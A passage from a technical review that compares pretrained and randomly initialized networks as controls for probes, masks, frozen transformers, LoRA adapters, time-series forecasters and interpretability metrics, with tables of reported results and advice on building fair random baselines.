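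In a separate test, the training and test sentences used different names, and the translation stopped working, apparently because it had fitted the particular names it was trained on. A flexible enough translation can itself contain the algorithm it is supposed to find in the model.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching a network to an algorithm is uninformative without some limit on the translation between them. Geiger and colleagues accept a match without such a limit as a minimal notion, because a translation that works lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training, which depends partly on how the network itself learns.

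Reachability is also a poor test of knowledge, because ten random transformers out of ten would pass it for addition, and whatever they have in common can't have come from training. It is still a clear idea, and useful for finding out what an architecture can do. Zhong and Andreas's result is not trivial either, because one fixed list of numbers per symbol is a much weaker encoding than the translations that Sutter and colleagues allow.

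The complexity of the required encoding is more informative. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations became good enough as a language model's pretraining progressed, and that a linear one came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a similar pattern with program length. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the school mathematics problems. After the developers trained it further, including on training data for that test, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score.

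## What happened when the same method was run on pretrained and random bases?

Researchers studying language networks were running this control by 2018, three years before LoRA, because they had a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun, from a frozen network's activations for that word. When a probe does well, one could argue that the network must have learned grammar, because such a simple classifier can't have worked it out by itself.

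Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this argument on LSTMs. They trained some on language modeling and others on tasks such as translation or copying the input. They then froze these LSTMs and fitted the same probes to them and to LSTMs with random weights. One probe assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. Another assigned it one of 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with the words around it and together come close to a full parse of the sentence. Zhang and Bowman credit Alexis Conneau and colleagues with an earlier random baseline, for probes of whole sentences.

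The table compares the random LSTM with a language model trained on 63 million sentences. "Word alone" is the accuracy of always choosing a word's most common tag, regardless of the sentence.

| Task | Share of labels used | Word alone | Random LSTM | Language model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 5.5 |
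| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 7.7 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% | 21.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the random LSTM came within about 3 points of the language model on part-of-speech tagging. It also beat every LSTM trained to copy its input, so training a base on the wrong task can make it less useful to a probe than leaving it untrained.

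Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing. A random LSTM mixes each word with its neighbors arbitrarily, but the words can still be recovered from the mixture. Given enough labels, a probe can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained new probes to identify the word a few places away, and these probes did better on random LSTMs than on any trained one. With 1% of the labels, most combinations in the test sentences are new, so memorizing stops working and the random LSTM does worse than the word-alone rule.

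The language model is the same in all three rows for each task, so the gap grows from 3 points to 20 because the probe is trained on fewer labels. With plenty of labels, the probe can work without much of what the network learned in pretraining.

### Masks on BERT

A probe adds a new classifier, which may learn the task on its own. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), Cao, Sanh and Rush tried to avoid this by removing parts of BERT instead. They trained a mask that keeps or drops whole neurons, along with a simple output classifier. For comparison, they trained an ordinary probe with one hidden layer and fine-tuned the whole network.

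The experiment used three versions of BERT. The first was fully pretrained. The second kept the pretrained word embeddings, but its encoder (all the transformer layers) was reset to random weights. The third had all its weights reset. The parsing score is based on how often the model finds both the word that a given word depends on and the type of relation between them. The score for names measures how well the model finds and classifies names of people, places and organizations, and it penalizes both missed names and false ones.

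| Task | Trained part | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Part of speech | Whole network | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Parsing | Whole network | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
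| Names | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| Names | Whole network | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

Resetting the encoder lowered the mask's score by only 6 points on part-of-speech tagging but by 33 on parsing. Cao and colleagues point out that the pretrained embeddings still carry information about individual words, which is most of what tagging needs. "The" is almost always an article, for example, and in Zhang and Bowman's newspaper text the word alone gave the right tag about 90% of the time. Parsing depends on relations between words. In "the dog that chased the cats barked", the word "dog" alone doesn't show that it is the subject of "barked". A network has to combine information from across the sentence, which the reset encoder has never learned to do.

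The version with only its encoder reset therefore keeps its pretrained word embeddings and randomizes only the weights that combine words. Someone who used it as the only control for tagging would conclude that pretraining contributed about 6 points, but the figure is 22 when everything is reset. Shen and colleagues' translation results had the same complication, because their best random transformers used embeddings from trained models.

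The size of the trained part also matters. On parsing, the gap between the pretrained network and the fully reset one is 47 points with a mask, 34 with a probe and 15 when the whole network is trained. Fine-tuning a fully reset network is the same as training from scratch, and it reached 84.4 on tagging and 74.5 on parsing. A network can therefore learn much of both tasks from the labeled sentences alone when all its weights can change.

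The masks did much worse on random weights here than the supermasks described earlier, probably because they had to keep or drop whole neurons, which leaves far fewer possible subnetworks than choosing each weight separately. That weakness is useful in a probe because it makes success better evidence about the base. On names, the mask scored higher than the ordinary probe on the pretrained network but 22 points lower on the fully reset one. It didn't have this advantage on tagging, where it did slightly better than the probe on the random networks too.

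Cao and colleagues also tried an even coarser mask, with a single bit for each of 72 weight matrices. With the pretrained network, this mask still scored well on tagging and parsing, while the ordinary probe's scores fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits don't include the output classifier, which has far more than 72 trained parameters, so they don't account for everything training added.

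The bases also differed in where the surviving weights were. After the heaviest pruning that didn't lose much accuracy, the pretrained network's surviving attention weights were concentrated in particular layers, which were earliest for tagging, later for parsing, and latest for recognizing names. In the network with a reset encoder, they were spread evenly across the layers. These two bases have similar scores on tagging, so for that task the position of the weights is clearer evidence than the scores that the mask was using something built during pretraining.

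### Removing the part that the mask found

Sometimes a mask works about equally well on trained and random bases. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick found this in *Break It Down* (2023) while testing whether networks split a task into separate parts. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images, each showing two shapes. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn one template for the whole pattern.

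They first trained a ResNet-50 on the combined rule. Then they froze it and trained a mask to leave a subnetwork that checks only "inside". They tested this subnetwork on two sets of puzzles, one where the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and one where it breaks the "touching" rule. If the network checks the rules separately, the subnetwork should do well on the first set and badly on the second.

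That result alone would be weak evidence, because mask training rewards this behavior. Given enough random weights to choose from, a mask might build an "inside" detector in a network that never had one. So Lepori and colleagues ran the same procedure on a random ResNet-50 and, with similar puzzles about grammar, on a random BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. The masks again produced subnetworks that did better on the rule the masks were trained for. The difference in performance between the two sets of puzzles did not differ significantly between the trained and random networks in any of six ResNet-50 comparisons, but it did in three of four BERT-Small comparisons.

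Their other test removed the subnetwork and measured what the remaining weights could do. Mask training doesn't reward these weights for performing well on any task, so their behavior depends much more on the base. If the trained network has a separate "inside" detector and the mask has found it, removing it should destroy performance on the "inside" puzzles but not on the "touching" ones. If the network instead uses a single template, performance on both should fall equally.

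In many of the trained networks, removing a subnetwork mainly damaged performance on the rule that the mask had isolated. In the random ResNet-50s, the leftover weights scored at chance on both sets. In the random BERT-Smalls, they often did well on the rule whose subnetwork had been removed and badly on the other, which is the reverse of what a separate detector would produce. The leftover weights of trained and random networks differed significantly in seven of ten comparisons. The three exceptions were all in ResNet-50 and included both rules of the "inside" and "touching" task, so for that task the control does not support the idea of separate parts.

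One reason for caution about the seven is that Lepori and colleagues tuned the mask settings only on the trained networks. For each trained network, they chose the settings that made removal most selective on a validation set, then used the same settings on the random networks. This favors the trained networks on selectivity, the measure that separates the two groups.

The trained networks could also do the combined task before masking, so removing a part could visibly impair their performance. Removing part of a network may have no visible effect on a latent ability, so this test would need to be modified before it could determine whether an adapter had uncovered such an ability.

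### Language models applied to images and bit strings

The studies so far tested language networks on language. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could also process other kinds of data with its main layers frozen. They trained new input and output layers for GPT-2, along with its positional embeddings and the scales and shifts of its normalization layers, which together make up about 0.1% of the network. None of these parts can move information between positions in the sequence, so only the frozen attention layers can do that.

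They then repeated the experiment with the frozen layers at random values. The tasks were:

- Bit memory: see five strings of 1,000 bits, then restore one of them after about half its bits have been hidden.
- XOR: compare two five-bit strings and mark where they differ.
- ListOps: work out nested operations on lists of digits, such as the maximum of several numbers.
- MNIST and CIFAR-10: classify images that arrive as a sequence of small patches.
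- CIFAR-10 by pixel: classify the same photographs in grayscale, one pixel at a time.
- Protein folds: assign a protein to one of 1,195 structural classes.

The random transformer solved XOR perfectly and came within 7 points of the pretrained one on every other task except bit memory, where it scored 75.8% and the pretrained one scored 100%. The pretrained transformer usually needed fewer training steps, from about half as many on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 to a fortieth as many on XOR.

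A random LSTM gives some idea of how much the transformer's architecture contributes. Even with extra features to match the transformer, the LSTM reached only 16.7% on ListOps. The random transformer reached 34.3% and the pretrained one 38.4%, so on this task the architecture added far more than pretraining did.

How much pretraining helped on ListOps also depended on the number of layers. With only the output layer and the scales and shifts trained, two pretrained layers scored 36% and two random ones 16%. With six layers, the scores were 38% and 35%. Lu and colleagues suggest that random attention mixes information between positions more slowly, so it needs more layers. But when they trained only the output layer, twelve pretrained layers scored 33% and twelve random ones 17%. The random network evidently needs both depth and trained scales and shifts to do well.

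### What changed when the learning rate was tuned

Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every task except protein folds. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used separate validation data to choose the best rate for each network and ran everything three times. They also fixed a bug in ListOps that had cut off long inputs and deleted the closing brackets, which made many of the problems impossible to solve.

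The main claim of the original paper by Lu and colleagues, that a frozen language model performs about as well as a transformer trained in full on the task, did not hold up. At a learning rate of 0.001, the fully trained networks were close to failing to train. With tuned learning rates, full training from random weights beat the frozen language model on all four tasks, by 57.6% to 46.1% on ListOps and by 77.8% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

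The frozen pretrained network still outperformed the frozen random one every time, though the size of the gap varied a lot. This is the comparison that matters for a random-initialization control.

| Task | Pretrained, fixed rate | Random, fixed rate | Gap | Pretrained, tuned | Random, tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 4.1 | 46.1% | 38.9% | 7.2 |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 6.3 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 0.5 |
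| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 6.5 | 66.3% | 61.8% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 2.5 | 54.7% | 44.2% | 10.5 |

On MNIST, the gap almost disappeared. Lu and colleagues had pointed out that their random transformer did no better than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels, and took this as a sign that the pretrained attention layers contributed something the architecture couldn't. Rothermel and colleagues got 98% from a random transformer, so MNIST no longer supports that argument. (Lu and colleagues themselves got 97.2% by drawing the random weights with the same layer-by-layer averages and spreads as the pretrained ones.)

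Tuning doesn't always help the random base more. On CIFAR-10 by pixel, it improved the pretrained network twice as much as the random one. An untuned control can therefore exaggerate the effect of pretraining or hide most of it, and no simple correction can fix this afterward.

### Forecasting with language models

Language models have also become popular for forecasting series of numbers, such as electricity use or exchange rates. Typically, a trained encoder turns the numbers into inputs for a frozen or lightly adapted language model, and a trained output layer turns its output into a forecast.

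*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these systems. OneFitsAll trains the positional embeddings and normalization layers of GPT-2, much as Lu and colleagues did. CALF adds LoRA to GPT-2, and Time-LLM leaves a LLaMA model frozen. The study compared each system with three simpler versions, which either deleted the language model or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26 cases, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

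If a forecaster works just as well without its language model, the adapter's success can hardly show that the language model knew how to forecast. However, the test compares each system with the best of three alternatives, which favors the alternatives when scores are close, as many were.

They also randomized the weights in CALF, in an experiment that people often cite as evidence that language pretraining doesn't help. They compared four versions on eight datasets:

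| Language model | What they trained inside it | Times best or tied for best, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | LoRA | 3 |
| Random | All weights | 8 |
| Pretrained | Nothing | 6 |
| Random | Nothing | 0 |

The random model performed best most often, but all its weights were trained, while the pretrained model was trained only through LoRA. Because the comparison changed both the base and which weights were trained, it is not a random-initialization control for LoRA. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that removing a language model while also changing other parts of the system, or the effort spent tuning it, amounts to testing a different system.

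The two versions with nothing trained inside the language model do allow a fair comparison. The pretrained one had the lower error in 14 of 16 cases, but never by more than about 3%. So Tan and colleagues had evidence of a consistent but tiny benefit from pretraining, which their count of wins obscures.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) replied with a much larger study, *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets at once and tested them on 17, seven of which were not used in training. They ran one design, in which GPT-2 stayed frozen, with pretrained weights, with random weights and with no language model. The table gives the mean squared error for five of the datasets (lower is better).

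| Dataset | Seen in training? | Pretrained | Random | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, hourly (ETTh1) | Yes | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
| Road traffic | Yes | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Exchange rates | Yes | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Wind | No | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| NASDAQ | No | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |

The pretrained model beat the random one on both error measures for 16 of the 17 datasets. But the version with no language model also beat the random one on both measures for 15 of the 17. Including a frozen random GPT-2 usually increased the error, probably because its twelve layers processed the numbers in arbitrary ways that the encoder and output layer couldn't undo.

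Comparing only the two bases would therefore be misleading here. On the traffic data, the forecaster does best with no language model, so the pretrained model's lead over the random one reflects harm from the random layers rather than a benefit from pretraining. On NASDAQ, the pretrained model has less than half the error of either alternative, so pretraining does help there. Across all the datasets, the pretrained model beats the version with no language model on six of the ten it had seen in training and on six of the seven it had not. Hazan and colleagues' test with every frozen weight set to zero served a similar purpose, and a version without the base is worth running whenever the task allows it.

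Random initialization hurt performance much less when Qiu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights. The randomly initialized model did better than using no language model on most of the datasets, and the pretrained model did better than the random one on only 12 of the 17.

The unseen datasets may explain much of the disagreement with Tan and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same kinds of series. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) argues that training and testing on one small dataset is a poor way to judge a frozen language model, because the encoder and output layer can adapt to that dataset. It recommends tests with few or no examples. But scarce data alone doesn't seem to be enough to show a benefit from the language model. When Tan and colleagues used only 10% of each training set, deleting the language model still did about as well as keeping LLaMA, and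 better than keeping GPT-2 in most cases.

### LoRA on a random language model

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) included the LoRA control that was missing from the CALF experiment. The researchers used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and turned each series into tokens by sorting its values into 1,024 bins. They trained copies of the model with pretrained weights and copies with random weights in four ways: updating all the weights, updating only the input and output layers, applying LoRA to the attention layers, and applying LoRA while also updating the input and output layers.

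Early in training, the pretrained copy had much lower error than the random copy with every method. After 128 steps with LoRA, its forecasting error was 20.1, compared with 154.5 for the random copy. By 4,096 steps, the two had similar errors. The apparent benefit of pretraining therefore depended heavily on how long training ran.

To explain the delay, Roger and colleagues measured whether different series update the weights in the same direction. In the pretrained model, the series did so from the first step. In the random model, their updates had almost nothing in common until between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then. Roger and colleagues don't fully separate the effect of what the model learned in pretraining from the effect of better-scaled weights, so the early gap could partly be due to the random model being hard to train.

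They also looked for structure in the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, using a method close to probing. They fed it 1,920 Wikipedia passages and trained one linear map to turn its activations at each token into a number, so each passage produced a curve. The training rewarded curves that resembled real series and differed from each other. The curves' nearest matches in a bank of 10,000 series included 686 different ones. With random weights, the same procedure matched 54, and with the pretrained model and random tokens, it matched 4. The linear map has 28,672 trained weights and could have produced some realistic curves from almost anything, so the 686 matches would mean little without the two controls.

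Random models may not always catch up with pretrained ones. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) compared language models trained further on time series with copies trained from scratch, and reported a gap that no amount of extra data would close. Roger and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, so their result doesn't rule out a lasting gap with other models or data.

### The scores side by side

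The table shows some of the comparisons in which both bases had the same trained part. The last four rows report errors, so lower is better there. The table omits Lepori and colleagues because their evidence comes from removing subnetworks rather than from a single score.

| Study | Trained part | Task | Pretrained base | Random base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Bowman | Probe, all labels | Part of speech | 96.9% | 93.8% |
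| Zhang and Bowman | Probe, 1% of labels | Part of speech | 94.8% | 74.5% |
| Cao and colleagues | Neuron mask and classifier | Part of speech | 93.4 | 71.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Neuron mask and classifier | Parsing | 86.9 | 39.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Input, output, positions, scales and shifts | Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% |
| Rothermel and colleagues | Same, with tuned learning rates | MNIST | 98.5% | 98.0% |
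| Rothermel and colleagues | Same, with tuned learning rates | CIFAR-10 by pixel | 54.7% | 44.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | Forecaster around a frozen GPT-2 | Electricity use | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Forecaster around a frozen GPT-2 | Road traffic | 0.401 | 0.416 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Forecaster around a frozen GPT-2 | NASDAQ, unseen | 0.735 | 1.955 |
| Roger and colleagues | LoRA, 128 steps | Mixed time series | 20.1 | 154.5 |

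## How should the random base be built so that the comparison is fair?

Pretraining changes the size of a network's weights as well as the knowledge stored in them, and an adapter's performance can depend on that size for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A random base whose weights are too large or too small may fail at a task that a better-built random base would manage, and the resulting gap between it and the pretrained base looks just like evidence of learned knowledge.

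### One extra trained number

The clearest example comes from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, in which Tan, Du and Feng measured how much information an adapter can hold. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes log₂(2,048) = 11 bits to store, so a sequence takes 704 bits. The tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. If a model gives a sequence probability p, a compression program can use it to store the sequence in log₂(1/p) bits. Tan, Du and Feng count the difference between 704 bits and this compressed length as the amount memorized.

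Their bases were small transformers with four layers, a width of 192 and 2.2 million parameters. One was trained on Wikipedia text, and another had random weights. They fitted the same rank-16 LoRA adapter, with about 197,000 parameters, to each. The table also gives the largest logit each base can produce. A logit is the score a network gives a token, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

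| Base | Largest possible logit | Bits stored per trained parameter | With one extra trained number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | about 27 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Random | about 3.8 | 0.71 | 3.23 |

When Tan, Du and Feng added a single trained number that multiplies all the logits, the adapter held more on the random base than on the pretrained one. Without that number, it had held four times as much on the pretrained base, which could be mistaken for proof that an adapter needs the features that pretraining builds.

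The limit of 3.8 follows from the way they drew the random weights. The network's last step before the output normalizes the 192 features, which gives the feature vector a length of √192. It then multiplies this vector by each token's embedding to get that token's logit. They drew the embedding entries from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, so an embedding has a length of about 0.02 · √192. The product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and it then equals 0.02 · 192, or about 3.8. If the other 2,047 logits are near zero, the favored token gets a probability of

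e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 45 / 2,092 ≈ 2.1%

Storing a token with a probability of 2.1% takes about 5.5 bits, so even the best adapter can save only about half of each token's 11 bits.

This cap doesn't fully explain the low score. The 2,048 training sequences contained 7.3 bits per trained parameter, so saving half of them would still have given about 3.6 bits per parameter, five times what the adapter stored. The adapter saved only about 1.1 bits per token, typically doubling the right token's probability. The small scale probably limits the adapter well below the cap, because reaching even half the largest logit requires the feature vector to be within 60 degrees of the right embedding, and two random directions in 192 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

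It is less certain that a random base can hold more than a pretrained one. The figures in the table come from single runs. Tan, Du and Feng also tried five kinds of adapter on the random base with the extra number, and four of them stored 2–7% more than on the pretrained base. But the pretrained base lacked the extra number, and adding it changed the results by between −0.5% and +9.6%. That difference could account for all four leads, but not for the 31% lead of the fifth adapter, which modified only the attention layers. It is safer to conclude that the two bases hold about the same amount.

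Random tokens are also a task on which pretraining can hardly help. The pretrained base's predictions suited English-like text, and it would have needed 1,165 bits to encode a typical random sequence. Its adapter therefore had to remove 461 bits caused by those poor predictions before any further reduction counted as a saving. On a real task, a well-scaled random base might still do much worse than a pretrained one.

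An experimenter can draw weights that are too small by using a standard deviation of 0.02, a normal choice for language models. This works well when training can change every weight, because training enlarges the small embeddings. If the experimenter freezes the embeddings, they stay small.

Badly scaled random weights also caused the failures of bias training and prompt training that Williams and colleagues and Hsu and Lai reported.

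### Kinds of random base

There are several ways to remove what a network has learned, and they leave different things in place.

| Random base | What remains from training | What a gap may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard initialization | Nothing | Anything training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Step-0 checkpoint | Nothing | The same, measured from this model's own starting point |
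| Matched Gaussian weights | The mean and variance of each weight matrix | Mostly how the weights are arranged |
| Matched Gaussian weights with trained embeddings | The above, plus what the model learned about single tokens | Mostly what the layers learned |

A step-0 checkpoint is a copy of the model saved just before training began. It includes every detail of how the developers set the starting weights, so nobody has to guess. But each training run has only one, and many developers don't release it.

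To make matched Gaussian weights, the experimenter measures the mean and variance of each trained matrix, then refills the matrix with random numbers from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The new matrix has roughly the same scale as the trained one but none of its learned arrangement. Two numbers per matrix can hardly contain a solution to a task, so the new weights keep very little of what the model learned. Lu and colleagues used much the same method for their best random transformer on handwritten digits.

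Normalization layers need separate treatment because their scales normally start at 1, not at random values. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) compares two versions of the same random transformer, one with the scales inside the layers set to 1 and the other with those scales drawn from the same bell curve as the weights. With the usual standard deviation of 0.02, a typical scale in the second version is about a fiftieth of its normal size, so the layers receive almost no signal. An adapter would therefore have far less signal to use in the second version, even though both have random weights.

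### When random and trained networks get similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared a step-0 checkpoint with both kinds of matched base. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for which the developers had released the step-0 checkpoints.

They were testing sparse autoencoders rather than adapters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each unit will stand for one concept. To check this automatically, they have a language model read passages in which a unit is active and write an explanation, such as "words about economic development". A model then has to use the explanation to judge whether the words marked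 in other passages are the ones that activate the unit.

In the largest model, these scores were about the same for the trained network and all three random ones. To check that the test could produce a bad score, Heap and colleagues also kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, so a researcher who ran the control only at that size would have overestimated how well the test works.

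On several other measures, the matched bases were closer to the trained network than the step-0 checkpoint was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weights grow during training. If so, using the step-0 checkpoint as the baseline makes the effect of learning look larger than it is.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained from random networks with one simple measure, how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random ones, they mostly kept responding to one or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". A unit that responds only to "papers" is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing.

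Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a much clearer difference. They tested 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, with about 50 example words each. They counted a concept as discoverable if the sign of a single number in a model's internal state separated its words from the rest of the vocabulary with a score of at least 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Concepts found, trained | Concepts found, random |
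|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 |

The two studies don't conflict, because their tests measure different things. A random network processes the token "papers" in much the same way every time, which is enough to pass Heap and colleagues' test. To pass Nalagatla and colleagues' test, a network has to process "dog" and "horse" similarly, and nothing in random embeddings makes those two words similar.

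However, their control doesn't show where in the model the concepts are. The trained embeddings of Qwen and Gemma were enough to find all 175 concepts without running any layers, so a random base with trained embeddings might have found most of them too. The study doesn't report that control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, includes a control of this kind. They trained a linear probe to predict places' latitude and longitude from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones overall, and clearly better toward the end of the model. A comparison with a fully random base would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the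 embeddings.

An experimenter should keep the trained embeddings when testing what the layers learned, but must randomize them too when testing whether an adapter could have learned the task by itself. Many language models, including the small ones of Tan, Du and Feng, use the same table for the embeddings and the output layer. Keeping the embeddings in these models also keeps the trained scale of the output, so it is hard to separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the output scale.

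### Settings that can favor one base

Many experimenters choose a learning rate for the pretrained base and reuse it for the random one. Zeng and Lee fitted LoRA to pretrained and random versions of RoBERTa, and the pretrained one did far better at the same rank. But they largely followed Hu and colleagues' settings for pretrained models, so tuning the random model better might narrow the gap. When Rothermel and colleagues tuned frozen transformers properly, some gaps shrank and others grew.

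The best learning rate can vary a lot even on a single base. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan, Du and Feng compared an adapter on the attention layers with one of about the same size on the feed-forward layers. The attention adapter stored 0.53 bits per parameter at a learning rate of 0.001 and nothing at 0.003, while the feed-forward adapter stored about 2.3 at both rates. A fair search tries the same rates on both bases and picks the best for each, using examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow.

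Training length matters for similar reasons. In Tan, Du and Feng's main experiments, adapters had stored 14–34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. Roger and colleagues' random language model caught up with the pretrained one only late in training. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) reports that, at rank 2, freezing one of LoRA's two matrices worked better than freezing the other. The advantage held in most of the study's checks but disappeared with longer training on one question-answering dataset. Scores at several training lengths are therefore more informative than a single final score, and training should continue until the random base has stopped improving.

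The pretrained and random bases need the same adapter in the same places. Tan, Du and Feng compared three adapters with roughly 37,000 parameters each on their small pretrained base. The adapter on the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter, the one on the feed-forward layers 3.06, and the one spread over both 2.99. All their LoRA adapters on this base stored between 2.0 and 3.4, while training the whole network gave 3.95. An equal number of trained parameters therefore doesn't guarantee an equal chance of success. The attention adapter also gained the most from the random base, so the gap between the bases depends on where the adapter sits.

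If the pretrained base keeps its trained output layer while the random base has a frozen random one, part of the gap between their results comes from that layer. The experimenter can train a new output layer on both bases or add a trained output scale to both. Adding the scale only to the random base would favor that base, though probably not by much, since the scale raised the pretrained base's result only from 2.80 to 2.96.

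During training, networks with batch normalization keep a running average of each feature's mean and standard deviation, which they then use to process new inputs. These stored values no longer fit once the weights are replaced. Suppose a feature in the random base has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, but the network still uses a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The ReLU would then let through more than 99% of inputs instead of half, and the feature would hardly distinguish between them. Running task inputs through the random base and measuring the averages again fixes this, and it requires no labels. Layer normalization, which most transformers use in this or a closely related form, doesn't have this problem because it calculates new values for each input.

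Both bases should have the same width. Using a smaller random network to save money is risky. Zhong and Andreas found that a random transformer can need far more width than a trained one to learn the same task.

Rounding can affect a random base's score. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how closely the activations of speech models reflect the acoustic differences between vowels. In random networks, the activations for different vowels pointed in almost the same direction, with differences as small as a millionth, and single-precision arithmetic loses most of the digits of such small differences. Switching to double precision raised one of the 5,985 scores from 0.794 to 0.891, although the scores reported in the paper moved by less than 0.01. Khaous and Wisniewski also let every network, trained or random, use its best layer, which is fairer than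 choosing a layer that suits the trained network.

### How many random bases?

A score from a single random base could be unusually good or bad. Méloux and colleagues propose a test that accounts for this. They named their paper after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the pictures. A random network can serve the same purpose as the salmon in an AI experiment, since any knowledge that a method finds in it must be an artifact.

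To run the test, draw B random bases, apply the same method to each, and count how many do at least as well as the pretrained base. Then calculate

p = (1 + number at least as good) / (B + 1)

If pretraining made no difference to the score, the pretrained base would be one more draw, and each of the B + 1 bases would be equally likely to come first. The pretrained base would therefore have a 1/(B + 1) chance of beating all the others. A small p means that a result this strong would be unlikely if pretraining made no difference.

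Researchers usually ask for a p of 0.05 or less. With one random base, the smallest possible p is 1/2, and with three it is 1/4. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random bases, because 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05, and the pretrained base has to beat all of them. If one of the 19 does as well, p rises to 2/20, or 0.10. Allowing for one such case takes 39 random bases.

Running more tests requires more random bases. With twelve separate tests, a common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, and reaching the corrected threshold takes at least 239 random bases. That is practical for probes, which train quickly, but much less so for adapters on a large language model.

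Méloux and colleagues used 100 random versions of BERT to test probes that judge whether a film review is positive. At every layer, a probe on the pretrained model did much better than guessing, but its performance was not significantly different from that of probes on the random models. For probes that identify parts of speech, the difference was significant only in the middle layers. They point out that the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it survives random layers.

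Variation among random bases can matter as much as the size of the gap between random and trained models. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measures how well language models' activations match recordings of people's brain activity. On one benchmark, models trained on children's stories scored 0.057 higher than random models and 0.053 higher than models trained on computer code. Only the smaller difference, between stories and code, was statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests. The study's statistics imply that it used no more than three random models, and their scores varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

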